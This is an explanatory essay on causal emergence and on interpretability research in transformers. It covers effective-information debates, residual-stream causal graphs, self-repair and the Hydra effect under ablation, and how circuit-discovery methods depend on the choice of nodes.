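In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his co-authors used effective information to argue that a coarse description of a system can contain more causal information than the complete fine one. They called this causal emergence, and the claim is controversial.

A layer of two neurons is enough to show the effect. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be 0 or 1, and let both neurons in the next layer compute $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Number the four states of a layer $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ from 1 to 4. States 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to state 4. If we set the first layer at random, the next layer is in state 1 three quarters of the time, so

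$$EI = \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 4 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

Grouping the states into $A = \{1, 2, 3\}$ and $B = \{4\}$ gives a coarse model in which $A$ always leads to $A$ and $B$ to $B$. Setting the grouped variable to $A$ or $B$ with equal probability gives an effective information of 1 bit, which is higher than that of the four-state model.

Most groupings don't help. If we group the states as $\{1, 4\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$ instead, both groups lead to $\{1, 4\}$, and the score is 0. Researchers have to search for the best grouping, and there are 15 ways to group four states and 4,140 to group eight. In *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe this search as a major obstacle for large systems.

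Merging the two neurons into a layer leaves the score at 0.81, because the vector $H = (h_1, h_2)$ has the same four values as the two neurons together, and setting it uniformly at random gives each value the same probability of 1/4. The score rises only when we merge values, as we do when we record only whether both neurons are active. A layer-level model that keeps the full vectors always has the same effective information as its neurons have jointly.

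### The choice of interventions

Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) quoted the information theorist Simon DeDeo in support of the theory. He said that high-level states describe the real causes and that a finer description would miss them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* that the whole effect comes from normalisation. In his example, seven of eight states lead to state 1, and grouping those seven raises the score from about 0.54 bits to 1 bit.

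In the four-state example, uniform noise over the fine states chooses group $A$ three quarters of the time, while uniform noise over the groups chooses it half the time, so the two scores come from different experiments. If we choose $A$ three quarters of the time in the coarse model too, it also scores 0.81 bits. Aaronson points out that under matching frequencies the coarse model can never score higher than the fine one, because anyone who knows the fine state can work out the coarse one. We can instead match the fine model to the equal group frequencies by setting the layer to state 4 half the time and to each of the other states one sixth of the time. The fine model then also scores 1 bit.

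In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel (2021) defends using separate noise for each level. Experimenters testing a light switch flip it up half the time and down half the time. If interventions on a coarse variable had to follow fine-level frequencies instead, he argues, the strength of the causal link between the switch and the bulb would depend on how many atomic arrangements count as "up" and "down". Hoel also compares grouping to error correction, in which a sender gets more information through a noisy channel by choosing the right signals.

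The light-switch argument is a good reason to test coarse variables on their own terms. It doesn't show that the coarse model contains causal information that the fine one lacks, since an experimenter who can set the fine states can run the same half-and-half experiment. Hoel concedes that no one has proved that effective information is the uniquely right measure of causation, and he considers this a better objection than Aaronson's. He and Varley also accept that the total mutual information between a system's past and future, calculated using the system's own long-run frequencies, never increases at a coarser level. They argue that the kind of information changes, with less of it repeated across variables and more of it available only from several variables together, as in XOR.

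Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, tried to show that causal emergence does not depend on one measure. They examined more than a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, and found cases of it in all of them. They explain this by two ingredients the measures share, sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity is one minus the probability of the effect when the cause is absent.

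*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) replaces effective information with these ingredients and no longer requires uniform noise. One version of the new score amounts to mutual information divided by $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of states. The four-state example scores $0.81/2 \approx 0.41$. If we group the states and keep the original frequencies, the score rises to $0.81/1 = 0.81$. The mutual information is still 0.81 bits, so the score doubles only because the divisor is halved. Aaronson's complaint about normalisation still applies to this version.

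This objection is weaker against the other version, which adds average sufficiency to average necessity and subtracts 1. Every state in the example is fully sufficient for its effect. But state 1 has a necessity of 1/3, because two of the three other states have the same effect, and the average necessity over the four states is 1/2. After grouping, both groups are fully necessary, so the score rises from 0.5 to 1, however often we set each group. Similarly, when the bird that pecks at anything red pecked at a crimson target, the target had to be red but not specifically crimson.

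Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that coarse descriptions can be more informative in this way, but thinks they offer better explanations rather than new causal powers. Every intervention on a coarse variable is also an intervention on the fine variables that make it up. To set the layer to $A$, we have to put the neurons into state 1, 2 or 3, and those neurons produce the effect. Dewhurst still considers Hoel's measure useful for finding the level at which a system is easiest to predict and control. This reading seems right for a trained network, because the weights are the same however we group the states.

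### Grouping states with different effects

In the four-state example, the grouped states all had the same effect, but maximising effective information does not guarantee this. A
counterexample has three states and some random transitions. State 1 leads to itself with probability 0.6 and to state 2 with probability 0.4. State 2 leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. State 3 always leads to itself.

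The fine model scores 0.731 bits. Grouping states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.758, the highest of any grouping, even though state 2 leads to state 3 with probability 0.2 and state 1 never does. The effect of setting the system to this group therefore depends on how the two states are mixed, just as the effect of total cholesterol depends on the mix of LDL and HDL. Hoel's original method weights the two states equally, which gives a probability of 0.1 of reaching state 3.

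The mixture also causes errors when we chain steps, as a network does with its layers. The grouped model predicts a probability of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$ of reaching state 3 within two steps. In the fine model, the probability is 0.08 from state 1 and 0.26 from state 2, or 0.17 on average. The grouped model is wrong because the two states are no longer equally likely after one step.

Hoel's 2025 version checks whether each coarse model stays consistent with the fine one over time and discards those that don't. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports another correction, taken from later work, that requires coarse states to predict the fine ones to a set accuracy. Both add a condition that effective information lacks. For a summary of a layer, this means checking its predictions against the network in addition to computing its score in bits.

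## Layers as nodes in a transformer, and the self-repair experiments

There is only one way to turn a layer of a plain layered network into a single variable, but "a layer" of a transformer can mean two different variables. The choice between them changes the causal graph and which effects count as direct.

### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An MLP layer passes the vector at each position through a set of neurons. Each layer adds its output to the vector it reads instead of overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

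An attention layer and its MLP layer form a block, and a "32-layer" model has 32 blocks. If $z^l$ is the stream after block $l$, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of its attention and MLP layers, then

$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

The attention layer reads $z^{l-1}$. In most models the MLP layer runs next and reads $z^{l-1} + a^l$, but in some, such as the Pythia models, both layers read $z^{l-1}$. After the last block, the model rescales the stream to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it coming next.

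### The state of the stream, or the addition to it

One way to define a layer-level variable is to take the state of the stream at all positions after a block. Each state determines the next, so the graph is a chain:

```
z0 → z1 → z2 → ... → z32 → logits
```

The state has to cover all positions because attention also reads the stream at earlier positions. Each state carries every earlier influence that can still reach the output, so copying a whole state from another run gives that run's output, as in a plain layered network. Only the last state directly affects the logits. Earlier states affect them only through later states, so holding the later states fixed removes the effect.

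The other way is to take what each layer adds, $a^l$ or $m^l$, as the node. Each addition stays in the sum, so it can affect every later layer and the final step that produces the logits. With 32 blocks there are 64 additions. If the layers run in sequence, $64 \times 63 / 2 = 2{,}016$ arrows are possible between them. If the two layers in a block run in parallel, the 32 arrows inside blocks disappear and 1,984 remain.

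| | State of the stream | Added outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variables between embedding and logits | 32 | 64 |
| Arrows among these variables | 31 | up to 2,016 |
| Variables with an arrow to the logits | 1 | 64 |

Setting $a^{10}$ to zero is a hard intervention on an added output in one graph. In the other graph, the chain, it is a soft intervention on $z^{10}$, which still depends on $z^9$ but through a different function.

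The 2,016 arrows are an upper limit, because a layer's output may not depend on everything in its input. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes how to test a single arrow by subtracting one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer and measuring how the later layer's output changes, without letting the change spread further. Its experiments that skip whole layers suggest that layers in the first half of a network build on one another, while those in the second half mostly refine the prediction. Many of the possible arrows between late layers may therefore be weak.

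### Reading a direct effect from a layer's output

Because the stream is a sum, researchers can estimate a layer's direct effect without ablating it. McGrath and colleagues give the derivation. After the last block $L$, the stream is

$$z^L = z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a^l + m^l)$$

The model divides this vector by its root mean square, $\sigma$, and multiplies it by a matrix of learned scales and then by the unembedding matrix. Let $w_i$ be the column for token $i$ in the product of those two matrices. The token's logit is

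$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(z^0 \cdot w_i + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^l \cdot w_i + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^l \cdot w_i\Big)$$

Each layer therefore has its own share of the logit, such as $a^k \cdot w_i / \sigma$ for attention layer $k$. Now replace $a^k$ with $\tilde a^k$, and hold $\sigma$ and all the other additions at their original values. Every other term cancels:

$$DE = \frac{(\tilde a^k - a^k) \cdot w_i}{\sigma}$$

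If the replacement is zero, the direct effect is the layer's share with its sign reversed. If the replacement comes from another prompt, the term $\tilde a^k \cdot w_i / \sigma$ remains, but it is usually small unless that prompt leads to the same next token.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses this calculation, called direct logit attribution, to study prompts that forbid the model from using a certain word. In the last three layers, the attention outputs lower the forbidden word's logit, while the MLP outputs raise it.

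The result is only approximate because $\sigma$ also depends on the layer. Suppose the final stream is $(3, 4)$, $w_i$ is $(1, 0)$, and one layer contributed $(0, 4)$. That layer's share of the logit is 0, so removing it while holding $\sigma$ fixed at about 3.54 leaves the logit at 0.85. In the real model, removing the layer also lowers $\sigma$ to 2.12, which raises the logit to 1.41.

Ablation instead gives the total effect, because later layers recalculate their outputs from the altered stream. The total effect is the direct effect plus the changes in all later layers' shares and any change due to $\sigma$.

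### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport, which should continue with "baseball". In each run they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the final token. They took the replacement values from 15 other prompts because a single replacement gave noisy results. They then recorded the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked highest.

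The researchers expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as losing its direct effect alone, since ablation removes that effect and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it did less. The damage from ablation also correlated poorly with the direct effect, except in late layers.

Changes in the later layers' shares explained the gap. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the logit by much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that had been lowering the logit now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named the attention layer's response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The broader term for such compensation is self-repair.

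They also compared the total response of the later layers with the direct effect of the ablated layer. At attention layer 23, a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how well the size of the loss predicted the size of the response, not how much of the loss the later layers restored. The effect was strongest when middle layers were ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the loss.

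The results rule out dropout as the explanation for this effect. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which might encourage backups. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) suggested it as a possible cause of a similar effect in GPT-2 small, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout and the model still showed the effect.

### Two mechanisms with the same total effect

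McGrath and colleagues use a small causal model to show how a component can have a direct effect but no total effect. The component $x$ copies the input $u$, and a later component $f$ responds to it:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Two choices of $f$ keep $y$ unchanged when we set $x$ to 0:

$$f(x,u) = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}$$

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

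On the input $u = 3$, the two versions give these values:

| | $f$ before | $f$ after setting $x$ to 0 | $y$ before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure | $-3$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Self-repair | $0$ | $3$ | $3$ |

In both versions, setting $x$ to 0 has a direct effect of $-3$ and a total effect of 0, and $f$ rises by 3. To tell them apart, we have to look at $f$ in the intact model. With erasure, $f$ was cancelling $x$ and stops when $x$ is set to 0, while with self-repair, $f$ was inactive and starts making the contribution $x$ made.

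In Chinchilla, McGrath and colleagues found that attention layers accounted for more of the response to early ablations, and MLP layers for more of the response to later ones. At layer 23, where the response was most predictable, nearly all of it came from MLP layers that erased less. So most of the compensation there came from weaker opposition rather than from another layer taking over.

A whole layer can also combine the two mechanisms. If one neuron erases less and another starts to help, the layer's share is only the sum of the two changes. McGrath and colleagues called whole layers "likely to be too coarse to capture all the relevant phenomena". They left open which attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) compensate, whether the same heads compensate in different contexts, and what these heads respond to in the stream. They also did not know whether the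 effect occurs across ordinary text, whether it restores information besides logits, or why it arises.

### Primary and backup heads

An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so each head contributes its own share of the logit. *Interpretability in the Wild* studied heads in a task called indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, contribute the most to raising the logit of "Mary" above that of "John".

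Knocking out all three lowered the difference between the two logits by only 5%. Other heads, called backup name movers, favored the correct name more strongly than before. Two negative name movers, which normally work against the correct name, opposed it less, and one began to favor it. The response to a single knockout therefore included both mechanisms in McGrath and colleagues' small model.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) lists the heads in each group. The number before the point is the layer and the number after it is the head:

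| Layer | Name movers | Backup name movers | Negative name movers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9.6, 9.9 | 9.0, 9.7 | none |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 10.7 |
| 11 | none | 11.2, 11.9 | 11.10 |

Ablating attention layer 10 would remove one name mover, four backups and a head whose effect opposes theirs. The resulting score would not show which heads mattered, and it could be small because their effects cancel. The ablation would also remove half of the backups whose response the experiment was supposed to measure.

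### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect on ordinary text instead of a single task. In Pythia models and GPT-2, they used a million tokens from a training corpus, and they used smaller samples for other models. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, and defined self-repair as

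$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the ablation, so the prediction improved. Rushing and Nanda's results were noisy even though they ablated smaller units than McGrath and colleagues did. They had thought that McGrath and colleagues' results might be noisy because removing a whole layer is such a drastic change.

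Some of the repair came from the final normalisation. Let $S$ be the scaling factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it. If no later layer responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

Removing a head often makes the stream slightly shorter, which makes $S'$ smaller than $S$ and enlarges everything that remains. If the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost two fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this as a rough figure. In one head they examined closely, zero ablation produced this repair on every token they selected, while resampling did so on about 91%.

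This repair happens in the function that computes the logits, so it isn't an arrow between layers in either of the two graphs. It also involves no backup component.

### Neurons inside a compensating layer

Rushing and Nanda also examined individual neurons in the last MLP layer. On each token, a few neurons accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

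In that model, the strongest repairing neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run, and lowered it less after the ablation. But the MLP layer as a whole almost always raised that logit. At the layer level, a helpful layer looks like it becomes more helpful, while at the neuron level, much of the change is weaker erasure. The strongest neurons don't explain all of the change, and Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer also change slightly, in ways that largely cancel out.

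### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Erasure can also happen without an ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring blocks add to the stream in ordinary runs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and $-1$ for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring blocks was about $-0.2$, with most of the opposition in the first two thirds of the network. Blocks further apart did not oppose each other on average. The pattern appeared only later in training.

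To test whether the earlier block causes the later block's opposition, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier block's contribution up and down. The later block's opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the later block sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, which looks like self-repair. They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

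*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) gives a different explanation based on single neurons. Most recent language models have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies a linear input by the output of a gate. A common gate function, SiLU, is slightly negative when its input is below zero. At an input of $-1$, the gate outputs about $-0.27$, so a neuron with a linear input of 2 produces about $-0.54$. If the neuron's output weights point in the same direction as its input weights, it subtracts part of the signal it read.

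In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, between 62% and 83% of the gates were closed at a typical token. Together, the neurons with closed gates made the MLP layer write against an average direction by 15% to 46% of its size. They opposed the previous block's contribution no more strongly than they opposed what the same block had written at another token, which there was no reason to correct here.

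Dam and Gopalakrishnan then continued training a small Qwen model while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function. The average cosine between neighbouring blocks went from $-0.184$ to $+0.021$, while a control with the usual gates ended at $-0.170$. The change made the model's predictions somewhat worse. These results show that most of the opposition depends on the negative part of the neurons' gate function. Layers may still reject particular features, since the effect varies widely between directions and the MLP amplifies some of them.

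The same mechanism could explain part of what ablation studies call self-repair. If the next MLP layer normally subtracts a fraction of its input, removing an earlier component's output also removes the subtraction it would have caused. The layer-level experiment would record this as compensation, even though no other component had taken over the removed component's function.

### Does a backup switch on?

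An ordinary ablation tests a component at a single replacement value, so it cannot show whether later components switch on after a loss or respond in proportion to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the value in steps. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons from their normal value (which they call a dose of 1) through the midpoint between the values for the two statements (0) to the value for the opposite statement ($-1$).

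At each dose $\lambda$, they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. The results mostly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A negative slope means that a component contributes more as the original signal disappears. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. A component that stayed inactive until the signal had nearly gone would not give a straight line.

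Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of a counterweight that was already active in the intact model. Their clearest examples support this, such as a neuron in Gemma that contributed $-2.1$ to the correct verdict before any intervention. But a straight line with a negative slope does not prove it. If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is $-1$, the component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 at the midpoint, just as an inactive backup would. In McGrath and colleagues' small model, $f = u - x$ also gives perfect self-repair without any switch, since it is 0 when $x = u$ and rises steadily as $x$ falls.

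In the name-mover task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, all with negative slopes. This shows that they respond gradually, but not whether each was opposing the name movers beforehand or doing nothing. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate. But the interventions differed, since removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, while swapping a neuron's value for the opposite one need not. The other main results come from one true-or-false task, and most of the components were chosen because their output weights favour or suppress words related to truth.

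### Finding components that matter only after an ablation

Whatever its mechanism, self-repair makes single ablations a poor guide to which components matter. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the name-mover experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the eight backups as well lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

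Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if a researcher measures each component only in the intact model, because removing either one alone has no effect. Their method therefore ablates each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It placed a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is below chance. A researcher has to choose the primary heads first, and the method tests heads rather than layers.

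*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite error, in which self-repair makes a primary component look unimportant. It compares this to a case from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock misses, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw.

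Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold some later components at their original values during an ablation, and average over many choices of which to hold. Their measure therefore lies between a direct effect and a total effect. With nothing held fixed, the backup name movers scored higher than the primary ones, 0.74 to 0.14. Holding some later components fixed reversed the order, with the primary name movers at 1.16 and the backups at 0.60.

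The effects of removing whole layers can also fail to add up. *Accordion* (2026) studies a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the prediction error by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. For layers 7, 11 and 15, the two figures were almost equal, at 16.32 and 16.49. One possible reason is that neighbouring layers adjust to each other's outputs, so removing only one leaves the others adjusted to an output that is no longer there.

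### Possible causes

Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates a model's components in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally damage a component, so that networks with some redundancy do better, but they call this conjecture. Rushing and Nanda consider another possibility, that many layers improve the prediction step by step. If one head doesn't do a job, the signal that it needs doing stays in the stream, and a later head can respond to it. In support, they report that backup name movers also move names in ordinary text, and that these heads start doing so in the task if given the stream that the primary heads normally read. However, some other kinds of head, including those that continue a repeated sequence, don't seem to have backups.

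Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, look for the cause of the Hydra effect in the training data. Text often contains several clues to the same hidden fact, such as its topic, and a model may learn a separate route for each clue. They trained small transformers on artificial data with this structure and on data with similar surface statistics but no shared hidden variable. The effect was stronger in the transformers trained with the shared variable. In a larger comparison, it appeared in a model trained on natural language and in models trained on text from an artificial grammar, but not in models trained on text without hierarchical structure.

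These experiments support a role for the data, but the accompanying theorem predicts more complete repair than researchers have observed. Under its assumptions, removing one of two redundant units does not lower the correct token's logit on average. In the Chinchilla model, however, about 30% of the logit drop from ablating a middle layer went unrepaired. Rushing and Nanda also found that repair was usually incomplete.

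## Circuits found and tested at different granularities

The self-repair experiments started from components that researchers already considered important. Circuit discovery is the search for such components. A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and the edges between them that reproduces most of the network's behaviour on one task. The name movers and their backups belong to a circuit that researchers traced by hand in GPT-2 small. Researchers now find most circuits with automatic searches, and the results depend on which units they choose as nodes.

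### How a search works

Most searches follow the same four steps:

1. Choose the nodes, such as attention heads and MLP layers, or single neurons.
2. Score each node, or each edge between nodes, by how much it matters for the task.
3. Keep the nodes or edges with the highest scores.
4. Ablate everything else and measure how well the model still does the task.

To compute the scores, researchers pair each clean prompt with a corrupted one that has a different correct answer. Activation patching then measures the effect of a component exactly, but it needs a separate run for every component. A widely used method called ACDC patches edges one at a time and deletes an edge if the output stays within a set threshold of the full model's. Attribution patching is much faster because it estimates every effect from one set of gradients. If a component has activation $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$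 on the corrupted one, and $L$ measures performance on the task, its score is

$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

This estimate can fail badly when the network is nonlinear. Suppose the output is $\text{ReLU}(a)$, with $a = -1$ and $a' = 3$. Patching raises the output from 0 to 3, but the gradient at $-1$ is 0, so the score is 0. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With the five points 3, 2.2, 1.4, 0.6 and $-0.2$, the average gradient is 0.8 and the score is $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$, close to the true effect of 3.

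Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe CircuitKIT, a software library that runs many of these methods on the same models, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They timed six of the methods on the name-mover task in GPT-2 small, with heads and MLP layers as nodes. ACDC took 55 minutes to search for and test a circuit, while the other five methods each took between 25 seconds and about two minutes.

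CircuitKIT scores a circuit by comparing its performance with the full model's on clean and corrupted prompts:

$$F = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on the corrupted prompts. As in other ablation experiments, the result depends heavily on the replacement values. For Llama-3.2-1B on the name-mover task, the component-level circuit scored 1.00 when the edges outside it carried values from the corrupted prompt, but 0.35 when zeros replaced the components outside it.

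### The choice of nodes limits the result

In the two-path network, whose output is $h_1 - h_2$, suppose the clean input is $(3, 2)$ and the corrupted one is $(5, 2)$. Only $x_1$ differs, so patching $h_1$ or $g_1$ changes the output and patching $h_2$ or $g_2$ does not. A neuron-level search therefore keeps $h_1$ and $g_1$. If the nodes are layers, the search has to keep all of $H$ and $G$, including $h_2$ and $g_2$. A better scoring method would not fix this, because the search cannot remove part of a node.

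Finer nodes make the search much larger. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 blocks, each with 32 attention heads and an MLP layer, so it has 528 components. CircuitKIT can also score single MLP neurons and single channels of a head's output. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and each head has 2,048 output channels, so there are 1,179,648 nodes at this level, over 2,200 times as many.

Eight ninths of these nodes are channels of attention heads, which most researchers would not call neurons. By default, CircuitKIT also calls each of the 2,048 numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream a "neuron". It scores the layer's 8,192 hidden neurons only if the user changes a setting. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* counts only hidden MLP neurons, so two "neuron-level" circuits can be made of different variables.

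The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. The 528 components allow about 131,000 edges, while the finer nodes would allow about 660 billion. Searches for edges therefore nearly always use whole components as nodes, and searches among neurons usually score the neurons rather than the connections between them.

### Keeping a component or only some of its connections

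Even with the same nodes, researchers can test a circuit more or less strictly. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* while investigating whether language models use different circuits for common and rare words. Their prompts contain five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. On each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC three times for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control condition. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

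The nodes were attention heads and MLP layers. Pythia-1.4B has 408 of these and 80,581 edges, counting those from the embedding and to the output, and ACDC kept 2.8% of the edges on average. Bayat Makou and colleagues then compared two tests:

- The edge-level test keeps only the selected edges. Every other edge carries the value from the corrupted prompt.
- The source-level test keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one selected outgoing edge.

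Suppose $h$ feeds both $g_1$ and $g_2$, which copy it, and the output is $g_1 + g_2$. If $h$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the full model outputs 6 on the clean prompt. Suppose a search wrongly leaves out only the edge from $h$ to $g_2$. In the edge-level test, $g_2$ receives the corrupted value, 0, and the output is 3. In the source-level test, both edges out of $h$ carry 3 and the output is 6, so the test doesn't detect the missing edge.

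The difference was large in the trained models. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured it on the core of edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this core had an accuracy of 0.12 in the edge-level test and about 0.97 in the source-level test, a gap of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M the gap was 22 points. The complete circuits in Pythia-1.4B reached only 0.88 in the strict edge-level test, less than the incomplete core reached in the lenient source-level test. The gap is wider in the larger model partly because the core leaves out more of each circuit there. It makes up 74% of the edges in Pythia-70M but 27% in Pythia-1.4B.

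This experiment compares nodes with edges, not layers with neurons. Both tests use the same heads and MLP layers, so the 85 points do not measure what a layer-level model loses. Bayat Makou and colleagues liken the source-level test to the coarse descriptions in Hoel's theory of causal emergence, but the comparison is loose because a coarse description represents the same system with fewer states, whereas the source-level test runs a larger part of the network. The source-level test is a reasonable way to check whether certain components are enough for a task, but it cannot show which connections are enough.

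### Testing whether different circuits do different things

The stricter test also changed what Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded about word frequency. Circuits for different frequency bands differed mostly because the search had been run again on new examples. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different bands shared 37% of their combined edges on average, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same band.

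To test whether the remaining difference mattered, they added the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits to the shared core and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, these edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by an average of 0.733 in the other conditions (97% as much), while an equal number of random edges raised it by 0.010. The ratio was lowest in Pythia-70M, at 81%. Edges found only with rare words helped almost as much with common words. In the four larger models, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy the core lacked. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, edges specific to one band also helped nearly as much on the others.

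A source-level test would have hidden most of these gains in Pythia-1.4B, because the core already scored about 0.97, leaving almost no room to see what the additional edges did.

The tests could also have found no difference because they were too weak to detect one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the upper three layers impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP layers there did the reverse.

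The tests detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their combined edges, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average ratio of $-0.06$. The pipeline can therefore find separate mechanisms when they run through different components. It would miss mechanisms that use different neurons inside the same component, since it never separates those neurons. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the null result for word frequency has the same limit.

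### Whole components against single neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* varies the size of the nodes. It covers six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name-mover task and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

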